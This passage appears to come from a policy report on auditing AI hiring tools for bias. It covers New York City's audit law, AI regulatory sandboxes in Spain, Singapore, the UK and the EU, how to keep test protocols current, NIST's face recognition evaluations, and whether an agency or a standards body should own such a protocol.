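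This is a good defence of passing the law in 2021, but a weaker one of leaving it unchanged. The evidence cannot show whether the law has reduced discrimination, because nobody knows how many employers use covered tools or what results the unpublished audits contain. By contrast, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 require notice and directly prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A prohibition gives the regulator a rule to enforce when measurements show bias, although someone still has to take those measurements.

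The main objection to publication is that it discourages honest testing. A published ratio of 0.6 can help a rejected applicant sue, while an employer that never tests creates no such evidence. The city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. If a missing audit counts as one violation, the maximum is $547,500 a year, but the law is unclear on whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job advertisement. If an employer sees a 1 per cent chance of that maximum fine, its expected cost is $5,475, which a lawyer could reasonably regard as cheaper than giving a plaintiff evidence.

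Some evidence suggests that employers reason this way. Wright and colleagues report that, in companion interviews, several audit firms described clients that had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers also know of one employer that removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

Even so, employers publish some bad results despite the fear of lawsuits. More than half of the audits in the larger collection contained a ratio below 0.8. People in the audit industry told the interviewers that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, so the published audits may be less selective than the Cornell figures suggested. But none of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. Employers may be willing to publish a low ratio for a small combined group but not one for women as a whole.

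Federal agencies are less likely to act since the federal government's retreat from disparate impact in 2026, but workers can still sue under the statute. A city cannot grant immunity from federal lawsuits, and full immunity would be unfair to people a tool had wrongly rejected. A state or national legislature could instead give employers a short period to correct problems they found and reported themselves, without cancelling claims for past harm. The city can discourage employers from withholding audits by setting a clear fine for each tool without a filed audit and by searching for missing audits itself.

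### What a report must contain and where to file it

Readers could not check many of the published audits because the reports lacked basic facts needed to recalculate the results or to tell which tool, employer and period they described.

| Item | What it lets a reader check | How often it was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Date the employer first used the tool | Whether an audit was in place when use began | 86% of audits |
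| Job or type of job | Whether the result applies to the post on offer | 62% of audits |
| Historical or test data | Whether the result reflects real applicants | 9% of reports |
| Auditor's name | Whether the auditor was independent | 3.4% of audits |

The law already requires the date of first use, so adding fields to the form will not be enough if nobody rejects incomplete forms. Gerchick and colleagues would also require a version number, the period the data cover, an explanation of how the auditor pooled or filtered the data, and the names of the people responsible for acting on the result. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a ratio changed in the 2024 audit because the tool was different or because the applicants were.

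A protocol should also require the numbers of applicants and selections in each group, including the group that did not disclose, with the employer's own figures separate from any pooled ones. Auditors should state the cut-off in use, the uncertainty interval for each ratio, their level of access and the rule used to reach any verdict. The report should open with a few sentences for applicants, since none of the reports in the Cornell study explained enough for a job seeker to act on. Wright and colleagues also want employers to publish results for the human alternative, because a candidate who avoids a tool with a ratio of 0.85 may end up with a recruiter whose ratio is 0.7.

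Employers should file the complete report with the regulator in a machine-readable format before they use the tool, and the regulator should publish it in a single register. The law leaves publication to employers, and some employers and auditors erased the 2023 results by posting the 2024 audit at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without a register, they could not tell whether, in the other cases, employers had missed the deadline or stopped using the tool. Employers should also keep a copy on their careers page, at a standard address, because applicants will look there first.

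A register of audits would still leave out employers that consider themselves exempt. A legislature could close this gap by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a one-page declaration each year. The employer would name any software that scores or ranks applicants, state whether it considers the software covered, and give its reason. An employer that claims exemption because it gives the score no more weight than the interview, for example 35 per cent each, would have to put that in writing, and an inspector could check the claim against its hiring records. Failing to file would be a breach whether or not the employer used a covered tool.

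## Regulatory sandboxes as a way to develop testing standards

Many of the faults in New York City's audit rules came to light only after the audits became compulsory. Auditors disagreed, for example, about which groups could serve as the reference for an impact ratio. A regulator could have found that disagreement earlier by asking several auditors to try the draft rules on a few real hiring tools. Regulatory sandboxes are well suited to such trials, but the programmes in Spain, Singapore and the UK have so far produced guidance at most, not a testing standard.

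### What a sandbox is

*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) gives the EU AI Act's more specific definition of a sandbox as a supervised, time-limited programme that a public authority must set up. Companies can use it to develop and train an innovative AI system and to test it, in real-world conditions where appropriate. Each project follows a sandbox plan. According to CIPL (2025), a think tank on data policy, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) made the sandbox a distinct regulatory model in 2016, and regulators have since used it in data protection, health technology and transport.

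In software engineering, a "sandbox" is an isolated environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside it. A company can use one without telling any regulator. A pilot is a limited trial of a product or method that anyone can organise. An employer who tries a CV-screening tool in one branch for three months is running a pilot, which would become a regulatory sandbox project only if an authority supervised it under a sandbox plan.

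Some sandboxes include an exemption from the law, but not all do. Article 57 of the AI Act protects participants from administrative fines for breaching the Act if they follow the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for any damage they cause. An applicant whom a tool wrongly rejected during the trial could therefore still claim compensation. The European Medicines Agency's *Regulatory Sandbox* similarly rules out using the agency's planned sandbox to lower regulatory standards.

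### From a trial to a standard

A sandbox for a CV-screening protocol could work as follows:

1. The regulator chooses real systems that are likely to strain the draft, such as a points table, a trained scoring model and a language model. It includes at least one employer that has never asked applicants for their sex or ethnicity.
2. The regulator, auditors, companies and applicants' representatives agree on the draft tests before anyone sees a result.
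3. Two audit teams test each system separately. They record their hours, the data they could not get and every point at which they had to guess what the text meant.
4. The regulator compares the two sets of results and traces each difference to unclear wording, missing data, random variation or a mistake.
5. The drafters revise the text, and new teams repeat the disputed tests. The original teams are less useful at this stage because they have already learned what the drafters meant.
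6. The regulator publishes the revised text with the costs and the record of disagreements, including the tests that did not work.
7. A standards body takes the text as its first draft and invites comments from organisations that were not in the sandbox.

Two teams could audit the same tool on the same records and reach opposite results if many candidates share the median score and only one team counts them as having passed. The drafters can resolve this with one sentence stating whether a median score counts as a pass.

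Even a small sandbox can reveal clauses that auditors read differently. If one auditor in five reads a clause differently from the rest, two independent auditors will disagree about it 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of the time. With 12 systems and a different pair of auditors for each, the chance that no pair disagrees is 0.68¹², or about 1 per cent. If only one team tests each system, the sandbox cannot reveal these disagreements, however many systems take part.

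The trial can also show whether the protocol is feasible and what it costs. If employers typically need 150 hours to assemble their decision logs and auditors need only ten to analyse them, the drafters should simplify the data request before they shorten the tests. Such a trial can improve most parts of a protocol, including the system description, the auditor's access, the instructions for explanation and security tests, and the report format.

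Rare harms are much harder to find. If 5 per cent of the hiring tools on the market have a serious fault, a random sample of 12 has a 54 per cent chance of including no faulty tools. The chance is probably higher in practice, because a company that suspects a fault has a reason not to volunteer.

A sandbox also cannot determine how much disparity is acceptable. If the tools in the trial had impact ratios between 0.70 and 0.90, the drafters might set the tolerance at 0.70 so that every participant passed. They would then be defining fairness as whatever current tools achieve. A legislature could instead choose the tolerance, using the trial's results to see how many tools would fail at each one and how many applicants an auditor would need to reach a verdict.

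### Spain's sandbox and its guides

Spain promised from the start to publish technical guides based on its sandbox's conclusions (*The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service launches the first call*, 2024). The organisers selected 12 high-risk systems in different sectors from 41 proposals, according to the introduction to the guides by AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI.

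The organisers wrote draft guides before work began in April 2025. The participating companies used these drafts while their systems went through simulated conformity assessments. They had technical assistance and, from June, the support of 40 expert advisers from universities, professional associations and business. Spain published the revised guides in December 2025. The 16 guides in AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act* are two introductions, 13 technical guides and a manual for checklists that cover 12 requirements.

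Companies used the guides before they were published, which is close to the first half of the route from trial to standard. AESIA reports that the guides are helping participants prepare for compliance and improve their internal quality systems. But this is the organisers' own observation, and the introduction does not identify which passages caused difficulty, how the 12 systems performed or whether independent testers obtained the same results. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a given clause worked in all 12 trials or was never needed.

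The guides also cover only part of what a bias audit needs. They deal with data governance, accuracy, cybersecurity and record-keeping, but none is devoted to bias or to explanations of individual decisions. An auditor could use the record-keeping guide to decide which logs to request from an employer, but would have to look elsewhere for how much bias to tolerate.

None of the 16 guides is binding. AESIA expects a European Commission working group to use them as a basis for European guides, but those would not be binding either. AESIA also plans to update its own guides as standards develop, so for now the standards are set to shape the guides, while any influence of the guides on the standards remains an aspiration.

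### Singapore's toolkit and assurance pilot

Singapore began with a software toolkit, AI Verify, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched in 2022 and made open source in 2023. The toolkit combines a checklist of a company's processes with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness for conventional predictive models. Companies can run it on their own systems, and it has no pass mark.

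In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to collect good practice in testing generative AI. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that 16 specialist firms tested applications from 17 organisations. Almost all the applications were already in use, mostly with people involved in the process. The Foundation published its main report and 17 case studies on 29 May 2025, according to its *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

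The testers examined whole applications, not just the language models inside them. The AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons for this, and both also apply to hiring tools. An error that is tolerable in a customer service chatbot may not be in a clinic, and every connection between a model and other software is another place where something can fail.

One weakness of the pilot as a trial of a common procedure was that each organisation worked with only one or two testing firms, and some of the pairs had chosen each other. The case studies show how different firms test different applications, but they provide little evidence on whether two firms would reach the same result on the same application. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) reports that the organisers also found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. When a procedure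 depends more on such experts, a standard has to define their competence more precisely.

AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* lists "inputs into future standards" among the intended outcomes. The immediate result was a consultation on a Starter Kit of voluntary guidelines. According to the Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit at that stage covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. It did not cover bias, so an employer would have found no method there for comparing men's and women's selection rates. The Foundation also planned to add the pilot's findings to its open-source tools and had already recruited the first members of another cohort. The work continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which again brings companies that use AI together with specialist testers.

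### Live testing at the UK's financial regulator

The FCA's AI Live Testing programme began working with its first firms in October 2025. FCA (2026) names seven firms in the first cohort and eight in the second. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, appears in both, so 14 different firms have taken part. The second cohort's projects include credit score insights for consumers, investment support and the detection of money laundering.

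The FCA runs the programme with Advai, a London company that specialises in automated AI testing. Having one technical partner makes it easier to compare methods across firms. But unless the FCA brings in another tester, the programme will reveal little about whether a different tester would interpret the same instructions differently.

Before the programme started, the FCA committed to publishing an evaluation (FCA, 2025). That report is due in the first quarter of 2027, and the FCA planned to publish a separate report on good and poor practice in late 2026. Neither is meant to be a technical standard, and the FCA intends to rely on its existing rules for AI instead of adding new ones. If the reports describe failed tests as well as successful ones, they could still help whoever drafts a protocol for credit decisions.

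| Programme | Scale | Who tested | Published result | Route into a standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's AI sandbox | 12 systems | Participants, with technical assistance and advisers | 16 guides | Indirect: a basis for European guidance |
| Singapore's 2025 pilot | Applications from 17 organisations | 16 specialist firms | Main report, 17 case studies and a draft Starter Kit | A stated aim, but no named standard |
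| UK's AI Live Testing | 14 firms in two cohorts | Firms, with the FCA and Advai | Evaluation due in early 2027 | None announced |

People who took part in regulatory sandboxes may also sit on standards committees and draw on that experience. But a committee that relies on its members' recollections cannot show the public which clauses worked in a trial.

### The EU's duty to run sandboxes

The AI Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026. A year before that deadline, only Spain had one, and 16 countries had not communicated any plans, according to a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, cited by Marcelin. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies three challenges for governments: building capacity, coordinating with one another and attracting companies.

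The European Union moved the deadline for setting up national sandboxes to 2 August 2027 in its 2026 amendments. Each country must have at least one, but several countries can run one together. The EU's AI Office may open another for the systems it supervises directly. If a project involves personal data, the data protection authority must help supervise that part.

The new date leaves little time to learn from sandboxes before companies need the results. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring begin to apply. By October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared. Under the draft rules for sandboxes, an authority may take three months to answer an application and another two months after the project ends to deliver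 its report. If a sandbox opened on the last permitted day and the authority took the full five months, the report would miss the December date, even without counting the time needed for testing.

Those draft rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), would also require authorities to publish technical specifications, benchmarks and testing tools developed in a sandbox if the material had "proven relevance" for compliance and publishing it did not infringe intellectual property. At the end of each project, the authority would write an exit report on the main regulatory issues, how the participants resolved them, and which measures or tools others could reuse.

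The authority could publish the full exit report only if the participant agreed. It could publish key findings that left out confidential information, and would presume information open unless the sandbox plan marked it confidential. In comments on the draft, the European Data Protection Supervisor asked the Commission to clarify whether the power to publish key findings applies only when a participant refuses to release the full report (EDPS 2026). The final rules should also require authorities to publish failed tests, which may lack "proven relevance" but can save the next drafter from repeating the mistake.

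The link between sandboxes and standards bodies is weak. Authorities would facilitate those bodies' involvement where appropriate, but they would not have to send them tested procedures, and standards committees would be free to ignore any they received. An authority and a committee could fill this gap by agreeing which draft standard the trial will examine and by when the committee will respond to the findings.

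The draft also creates a problem for bias audits because it admits only systems that are not yet on the market or are about to be substantially modified. A new hiring tool has no record of past decisions, so auditors could not practise the most important calculation in an audit of a tool in use. They would need either a supervised real-world trial long enough to produce decisions or an existing tool that its seller was about to substantially modify. Singapore's organisers avoided this problem by accepting AI applications already in production.

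Bias tests may also need sensitive data. The EDPS pointed out that the AI Act's special rule on reusing personal data in a sandbox covers only systems developed in the public interest, and that other projects need their own legal basis. Article 4a, added later, could provide that basis for detecting bias, under the strict conditions described earlier.

In December 2026 the member states also agreed a recommendation on sandboxes in general. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that it includes guidance on collecting and analysing results. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) describes the Commission's original proposal as non-binding but sees it as an attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The Commission meant the proposal for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to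 Europalov. It is therefore unlikely to settle how AI sandboxes share their findings.

### Volunteers, secrecy and regulatory closeness

Regulators see only a few unusual companies in a sandbox. Participants volunteer, and the EU draft would have authorities consider the maturity and economic viability of each project, which favours well-organised applicants. A bank with complete records may find a protocol cheap and easy to follow, while a small employer could spend weeks looking for the same data. Such a sample can still reveal ambiguous wording in the protocol, but a realistic estimate of cost requires more varied participants. Regulators should therefore reserve places for organisations with incomplete records, and try the revised protocol on a random selection of companies before making it compulsory.

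Choosing participants only by sector can also hide the cause of a problem. The EDPS recommends combining sector-specific sandboxes with technology-specific ones, because bias in language models can affect several sectors. If a language model gives lower ratings to CVs with unusual phrasing, a hiring sandbox might treat this as a recruitment problem. A second trial with loan applications could show that the model reacts to the phrasing itself. The standard could then include one test for both uses.

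Companies can also choose between countries, and Marcelin warns that they may look for the least strict sandbox, especially if some authorities have fewer resources than others. Two authorities could check whether they are equally strict by applying the same draft standard to the same system and comparing their reports.

Confidentiality is a more serious objection, because it can distort the evidence as well as reduce it. Suppose a draft test works on eight of 12 systems and breaks down on the other four. If seven of the eight participants for whom it worked agree to publication, but only one of the other four does, the published results will show a success rate of 88 per cent (seven in eight), when the true rate is 67 per cent. Withholding results would also defeat one purpose of the sandboxes, since *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, promises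 that the lessons will be available to all AI innovators.

The authority can publish much of what a standards body needs to know without revealing the company's name or trade secrets such as the model's parameters. For example, it can report that two teams read a clause differently, that a test took 80 hours or that an employer had no record of applicants' ethnicity. It should make publication a condition of entry and agree the list of facts to be published in the sandbox plan, before a participant knows whether the results will be embarrassing. Some companies would then stay away, but a trial whose failures remain secret is a poor basis for a rule that everyone else must follow.

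Regulators may also become too close to the companies they help. CIPL presents sandboxes as "collaborative compliance", in which regulators and participants design practical approaches together. This cooperation helps show why a test is impractical, but the regulator may become reluctant to fail a system it has spent months improving, or may write a standard that suits its participants' products. Under the EU draft, leaving a sandbox would give no presumption of conformity and would not count as approval to sell the system.

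That protects the public from a misleading certificate, but the standard itself could still be biased. Different officials should run the sandbox and enforce the law, and the authority should publish the changes to the draft that participants request. Applicants' representatives and companies outside the sandbox should also have a say before a committee adopts the text. These precautions require staff, and Marcelin cites a World Bank warning that administrative burdens and a lack of resources can outweigh a sandbox's benefits. A regulator with the resources for only a few projects would do better to assign two audit teams to each than to admit more companies and test every system once.

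Finally, a participant may replace its model soon after the trial. The results then no longer describe the system in use, but the lessons about the procedure can still apply. If two teams disagreed about tied scores, the clearer wording will remain useful for any tool that produces ties. To find out which instructions stop working when a system changes, the authority can include a planned update in the trial and have both teams repeat the audit. For example, a seller might replace numerical scores with written summaries of each candidate. The selection-rate test would still work if recruiters' decisions were on record, but the instructions for counting scores above a cut-off would not, so the drafters would know to add a separate clause for free text.

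## Keeping the protocol current

An audit result can go out of date because the seller changes the system, the applicant pool changes, or developers adopt technology that the tests were not written for. A new audit deals with a changed system, and monitoring between audits can reveal a changed applicant pool. If the tests do not cover the new technology, someone has to revise the protocol, because auditing more often with the old one achieves little.

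### Triggers for a new audit

A seller may update a hiring tool every week, so a protocol cannot require a full audit after each update. It can instead require a replay, in which the auditor runs a confidential set of applications through each updated version and compares its decisions with the audited version's.

Suppose the set contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the audited version selected 400 of each, and an update changes 60 decisions. If the changes affect both groups equally, the impact ratio stays at 1. If the updated tool instead selects 30 more men and 30 fewer women, the ratio falls to 0.86 (370/430). The trigger should therefore depend on the change in each group's selection rate as well as the number of changed decisions.

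Each update must be compared with the audited version, not with the version before it. Otherwise, a protocol that ignores any drop in the ratio of less than 0.03 would ignore ten successive drops of 0.02, which together take the ratio from 1 to 0.8.

Some changes should trigger a new audit whatever the replay shows, because the stored applications cannot represent them. These include using the tool for a different kind of job or in another language, and letting it reject people whom a recruiter used to review. Replacing the underlying language model should also trigger an audit, since GPT-3.5 favoured white names in paired tests and most later models favoured Black ones. An employer that rents its tool may not know about such a replacement, so its contract should require the seller to tell it. No list of triggers will be complete, so every result also needs an expiry date. New York's limit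 of one year is a reasonable default.

### Monitoring between audits

A tool can start to produce unequal results without any change to its files. Suppose a tool selects half of experienced applicants and a fifth of recent graduates, whatever their sex. In the audit, 80 per cent of the men and 80 per cent of the women are experienced, so it selects 44 per cent of each. The employer then advertises at a women's college, and the share of female applicants with experience falls to 40 per cent. The tool now selects 32 per cent of women and still selects 44 per cent of men, so the impact ratio for women is 0.73.

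*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* explains that India's TEC 57050 calls bias "emergent" when it arises because a model is used in a new environment. A version fingerprint cannot detect this bias, so the employer has to keep monitoring selection rates.

How quickly the employer notices depends on how it groups the records. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply each month, and the alarm is set to give about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over 12 monthly checks. Separate monthly checks then have only a 57 per cent chance of catching this fall within six months, while a single check of all six months' records has a 92 per cent chance. A protocol could require both, because the monthly check will catch a sudden collapse sooner.

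After an alarm, the auditor can run the stored applications through the system again. If the decisions are the same as before, a change in the applicant pool probably caused the alarm, and the employer has to ask whether the job requires experience. If the decisions are different, somebody has altered the system.

Small employers will rarely have enough applicants for such checks, but they can still track the make-up of the applicant pool, such as the share of recent graduates or the number of applications in each language. This doesn't require recording anyone's sex or ethnicity, and a large shift is a reason to look more closely.

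### When the technology outgrows the test

TEC wrote its standard mainly for tabular data and supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. That describes a credit model that uses income and debt, but not a language model that summarises CVs. In 2025 two members of TEC's staff and a researcher at a defence ministry institute proposed extending the standard to images, free text and generative AI.

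For images, the proposal distinguishes three sources of bias. A dataset may contain too few people from some groups, lighting or camera angle may differ between groups, and the people who label the images may use vague or loaded categories. One suggested check is to convert visual attributes into a table, so that auditors can apply the existing statistical tests. Another is to train a program to guess which dataset an image came from. If it usually guesses correctly, the datasets differ in consistent ways, and a model trained on one may do badly elsewhere.

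For text, the proposal includes the Word Embedding Association Test. Many language programs represent each word as a list of numbers, and the test measures how similar these lists are. If "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.30 to male words and 0.20 to female words, its association with men is the difference, 0.10. The proposal also includes swapping "he" and "she" in test data and comparing the results. For large language models, it adds tests that measure the sentiment of generated text and compare the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences.

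Some of these tests suit a hiring audit much better than others. Swapping the pronouns in a CV is another paired test, so it measures the model's decisions. The word association test measures how the model represents language, and a model could link engineering with men but still select men and women equally. The probability tests need figures that the provider of a rented service may not disclose. The proposal sets no thresholds for the new tests, so users of a revised standard would still have to set their own pass rule.

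The proposal also does not cover agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as shopping and booking appointments. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for bias in such everyday tasks because the EU AI Act and New York's law concentrate on listed uses such as employment. They took activities from a national survey of how Americans spend their time and had GPT-5.4 write a scenario with two reasonable options for each. The model then chose between them while playing 20 different characters from each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or politics.

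The study found 506 scenarios with a statistically significant difference between groups, across all 17 areas of life in the survey. In 20 scenarios about how to contact someone, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal channel 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for white, Black and Asian characters. An agent that made this assumption about a real user might telephone a clinic instead of booking online, or text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate. The user would then have fewer records to support a later complaint, a harm that hiring and credit audits would not look for.

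An existing protocol could not simply add these scenarios, because the impact ratio requires a favourable outcome and neither option here is clearly better. Alexander and colleagues used the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. With six racial groups of 20 characters each, all equally likely to choose either option, that difference would average about 28 percentage points by chance alone. A fixed tolerance of ten points would therefore be useless at this sample size.

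The search was designed to find disparities, so the 506 cases do not show how common they are. If a scenario showed no significant difference, the model could write up to three replacements. Even if no real differences existed, this procedure could have produced up to about 149 significant results from the 804 combinations of activity and group characteristic. It produced more than three times as many, and when the researchers ran 306 of the cases on two other models, the groups ranked in the same order more than 90 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that models rely on stated identities in many kinds of task, but weaker evidence about agents in use, which may have to infer a user's identity and may know much more about the person.

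A protocol cannot test every daily activity, so someone has to choose which ones to include. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 Americans which of two cases more urgently needed review, and the area of life explained only 6.4 per cent of the variation in priority. Adding "health" to the protocol and leaving out "shopping" would therefore be a poor way to follow the public's concerns. Participants also tended to set aside disparities that matched their own stereotypes, so the protocol can draw new tests from public suggestions but should not drop existing tests because of them.

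### A stable core and a changing catalogue

ISO reviews each of its international standards at least every five years, when its national members decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the text. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023, so its review is due by 2028. A revision can then take years. NIST took four years to update its 2017 guidelines on digital identity, going through two drafts and 6,000 public comments, according to Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025). That pace is acceptable for a protocol's definitions but much too slow for its tests of language models.

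Dividing the protocol into parts lets each change at its own speed:

| Part | Contents | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Definitions, burden of proof, tolerances, access, form of the report | Every five years |
| Test catalogue | Procedures and formulas for each type of system | Once a year |
| Test data | CVs, names and prompts | Partly replaced every year |

The tolerances belong in the core because changing them is a political decision. But a new test can also reverse a verdict even if the tolerance stays the same. For example, New York's choice to use the median instead of the employer's own cut-off could have this effect. The maintainers should run each proposed test on systems that already have results, in a sandbox if one is available, and publish how many verdicts would change. If many would, the proposal needs a public consultation like the one for the core.

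Every certificate should state the editions of the core, the catalogue and the test data, next to the fingerprint of the system. Suppose a tool has an impact ratio of 0.84 in 2027 and 0.78 in 2028, after a new edition of the catalogue changed the formula. If the 2027 version gets 0.76 on the new test, the tool has improved slightly even though its reported ratio fell. The protocol should require the auditor to run the new test on both versions whenever a formula changes, which is possible only if the seller keeps the old version.

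A transition period gives companies time to adapt. For the first year, auditors could report the result of a new test without counting it towards the verdict, and existing certificates could remain valid until they expire. The maintainers would need a faster procedure for serious faults, such as a formula that cannot detect a disparity already harming applicants, because waiting a year to replace it would protect companies while the harm continued.

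### A test that a public laboratory keeps running

NIST's face recognition evaluations are a rare example of a test that a public laboratory has maintained through several generations of technology. In 2023 NIST split the programme, long known as the Face Recognition Vendor Test, into one evaluation for recognition and another for other kinds of face analysis, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?*.

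Developers send NIST a compiled program that works with a standard interface, and the laboratory runs it as a black box. NIST (2020) describes this arrangement for one-to-many searches. Many submissions are prototypes that are not yet on sale. The programme accepts submissions continuously, but NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) limits each developer to one every four months in the main tracks.

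One reason for the limit, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is to slow down developers who tune their programs to the test data. The same problem would arise with a bank of CVs. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40 per cent of men and 32 per cent of women in the long run, and the bank contains 1,000 CVs from each group. The developer makes small changes that have no real effect on these rates and submits every version. If the random errors were independent, the best of 20 versions would show a gap of about four percentage points instead of eight. A developer limited to one submission every four months could submit three versions a year, and the best of those would show a gap of about six points. The gap would shrink less if the versions made mostly the same decisions.

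Keeping test data secret is a stronger protection against developers training on them. In its newer AI Technology Evaluation, NIST tests models on datasets that only the organisation supplying the data can see. But outsiders cannot check secret data for mistakes. A protocol for hiring tools could replace a third of its test CVs each year and publish the retired ones, so that critics could check them once developers can no longer benefit from training on them. The CVs that remain would make it easier to compare results from one year to the next.

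#### What NIST measures for each group

A one-to-one program checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. A one-to-many program searches a database for a face. A false positive occurs when a program wrongly matches photographs of two different people, and a false negative occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

For one-to-one programs, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* divides people into five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, which makes 50 combinations. The laboratory sets each program's threshold so that it wrongly matches three in 100,000 pairs overall, then calculates the rate for each combination at that same threshold. Most real systems also use one threshold for everyone. If a researcher adjusted the threshold for each group until the false positive rates were equal, the results would not show the disparity that travellers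 would still face at an airport.

NIST summarises the groups' false match rates in several ways. If four groups have rates of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in 100,000, the worst rate is eight times the best. It is also 2.83 times the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four rates. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 requires the ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean, along with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. Anyone who follows the standard can therefore compare results with NIST's.

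One-to-many results also depend on who is in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an example in which one program raised a false alarm about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The test database contained 94,115 women from East Asia and 27,994 from Eastern Europe, so an East Asian woman had 3.4 times as many chances of being confused with someone similar. If false alarms rise in proportion to those chances, the program itself still accounts for a factor of about 60. The same program could have a very different disparity with another country's database, so a certificate from a central laboratory cannot replace a test on the operator's own data.

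#### The 2019 findings and the programme today

In the programme's best-known report on bias, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

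When face recognition programs were tested on good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several programs developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. Some highly accurate one-to-many programs showed no detectable difference in false positives, so the disparities were not inevitable. Because programs varied widely, Grother and colleagues advised operators to test the specific program they use, with their own images.

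These findings are about programs from 2019, and a buyer today needs newer results. NIST reported that the share of searches that failed to find a matching face had already fallen from 5 per cent in 2010 to 4 per cent in 2014 and 0.2 per cent in 2018. That improvement would have been harder to measure clearly without a continuing test.

*NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the leading programs' scores had almost converged on the older one-to-one tests, and developers were competing more on difficult images and on differences between demographic groups. The differences between groups remained in September (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). A test can therefore become too easy to rank products by overall accuracy but still show how their performance differs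 between groups.

NIST also changes the conditions of entry. In October 2026 it began requiring new participants in the one-to-many evaluation to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). Such a rule saves the laboratory work, but it also keeps the weakest new products out of the results, so anyone comparing averages from before and after the change has to allow for that.

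If a protocol relies on one laboratory, an interruption there stops all testing. NIST suspended its face and iris evaluations for a system upgrade in August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. The evaluations stopped again that October, when NIST processed no submissions because of the US government shutdown (Biometric Update's *Biometrics identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*). New results were appearing again by early 2026. If the law had required a fresh certificate before each sale, the shutdown would have blocked new products whatever their quality. A protocol needs a second laboratory that can run the same tests, or a rule that briefly extends existing certificates.

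Hiring would be harder to test in this way because experts may disagree about which of two candidates is better, whereas two photographs either show the same person or they don't. A public laboratory could still run paired tests and replay stored applications, because neither requires a correct answer. Employers would also need their own audits, because the laboratory could not test their cut-offs or their recruiters' decisions.

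### How often to revise

Frequent revision helps the people an AI system is used to judge, since an old test may miss a new product's faults. But it also makes results harder to compare and burdens small firms more. Suppose a seller needs 200 hours to prepare for each new edition of the catalogue. That is half an hour per customer for a seller with 400 customers, but 200 hours per customer for a firm that built a tool for a single client. A second edition each year would take the small firm another 200 hours.

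Publishing a new edition on a fixed date each year is a sensible compromise, because firms can plan for it and the tests will seldom be more than a year behind. The maintainers can reduce the cost further by publishing free software that runs the tests. Small firms could also use the previous edition for one more year, unless the new one corrects a serious fault or their system is of a type that the old edition did not cover. For example, a firm that has replaced its points table with a language model should not be able to use an edition written only for points tables.

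Each edition should also remove tests, or the catalogue will become more expensive every year. If every product gets a perfect score on a test, the maintainers should check the results for each group and submit a deliberately biased system before dropping it, because the test may be unable to detect bias.

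## Government agencies or standards bodies: who should own the protocol

A protocol with a new edition every year needs an owner to decide what goes into the text, pay for its upkeep and answer for its mistakes. The obvious candidates are a government agency and a standards body, but experience in Europe, India and the United States suggests that neither should do all of this alone.

### The case for an agency

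The argument for an agency is that setting the tolerance, like choosing the measure, is a political decision. Voters should therefore be able to remove the people who set it, or at least those who appointed them, which they can't do with a standards committee.

An agency can also demand records, fine companies that refuse to supply them, and test companies that have not volunteered. If the same agency writes and enforces the protocol, it will soon learn which clauses companies exploit.

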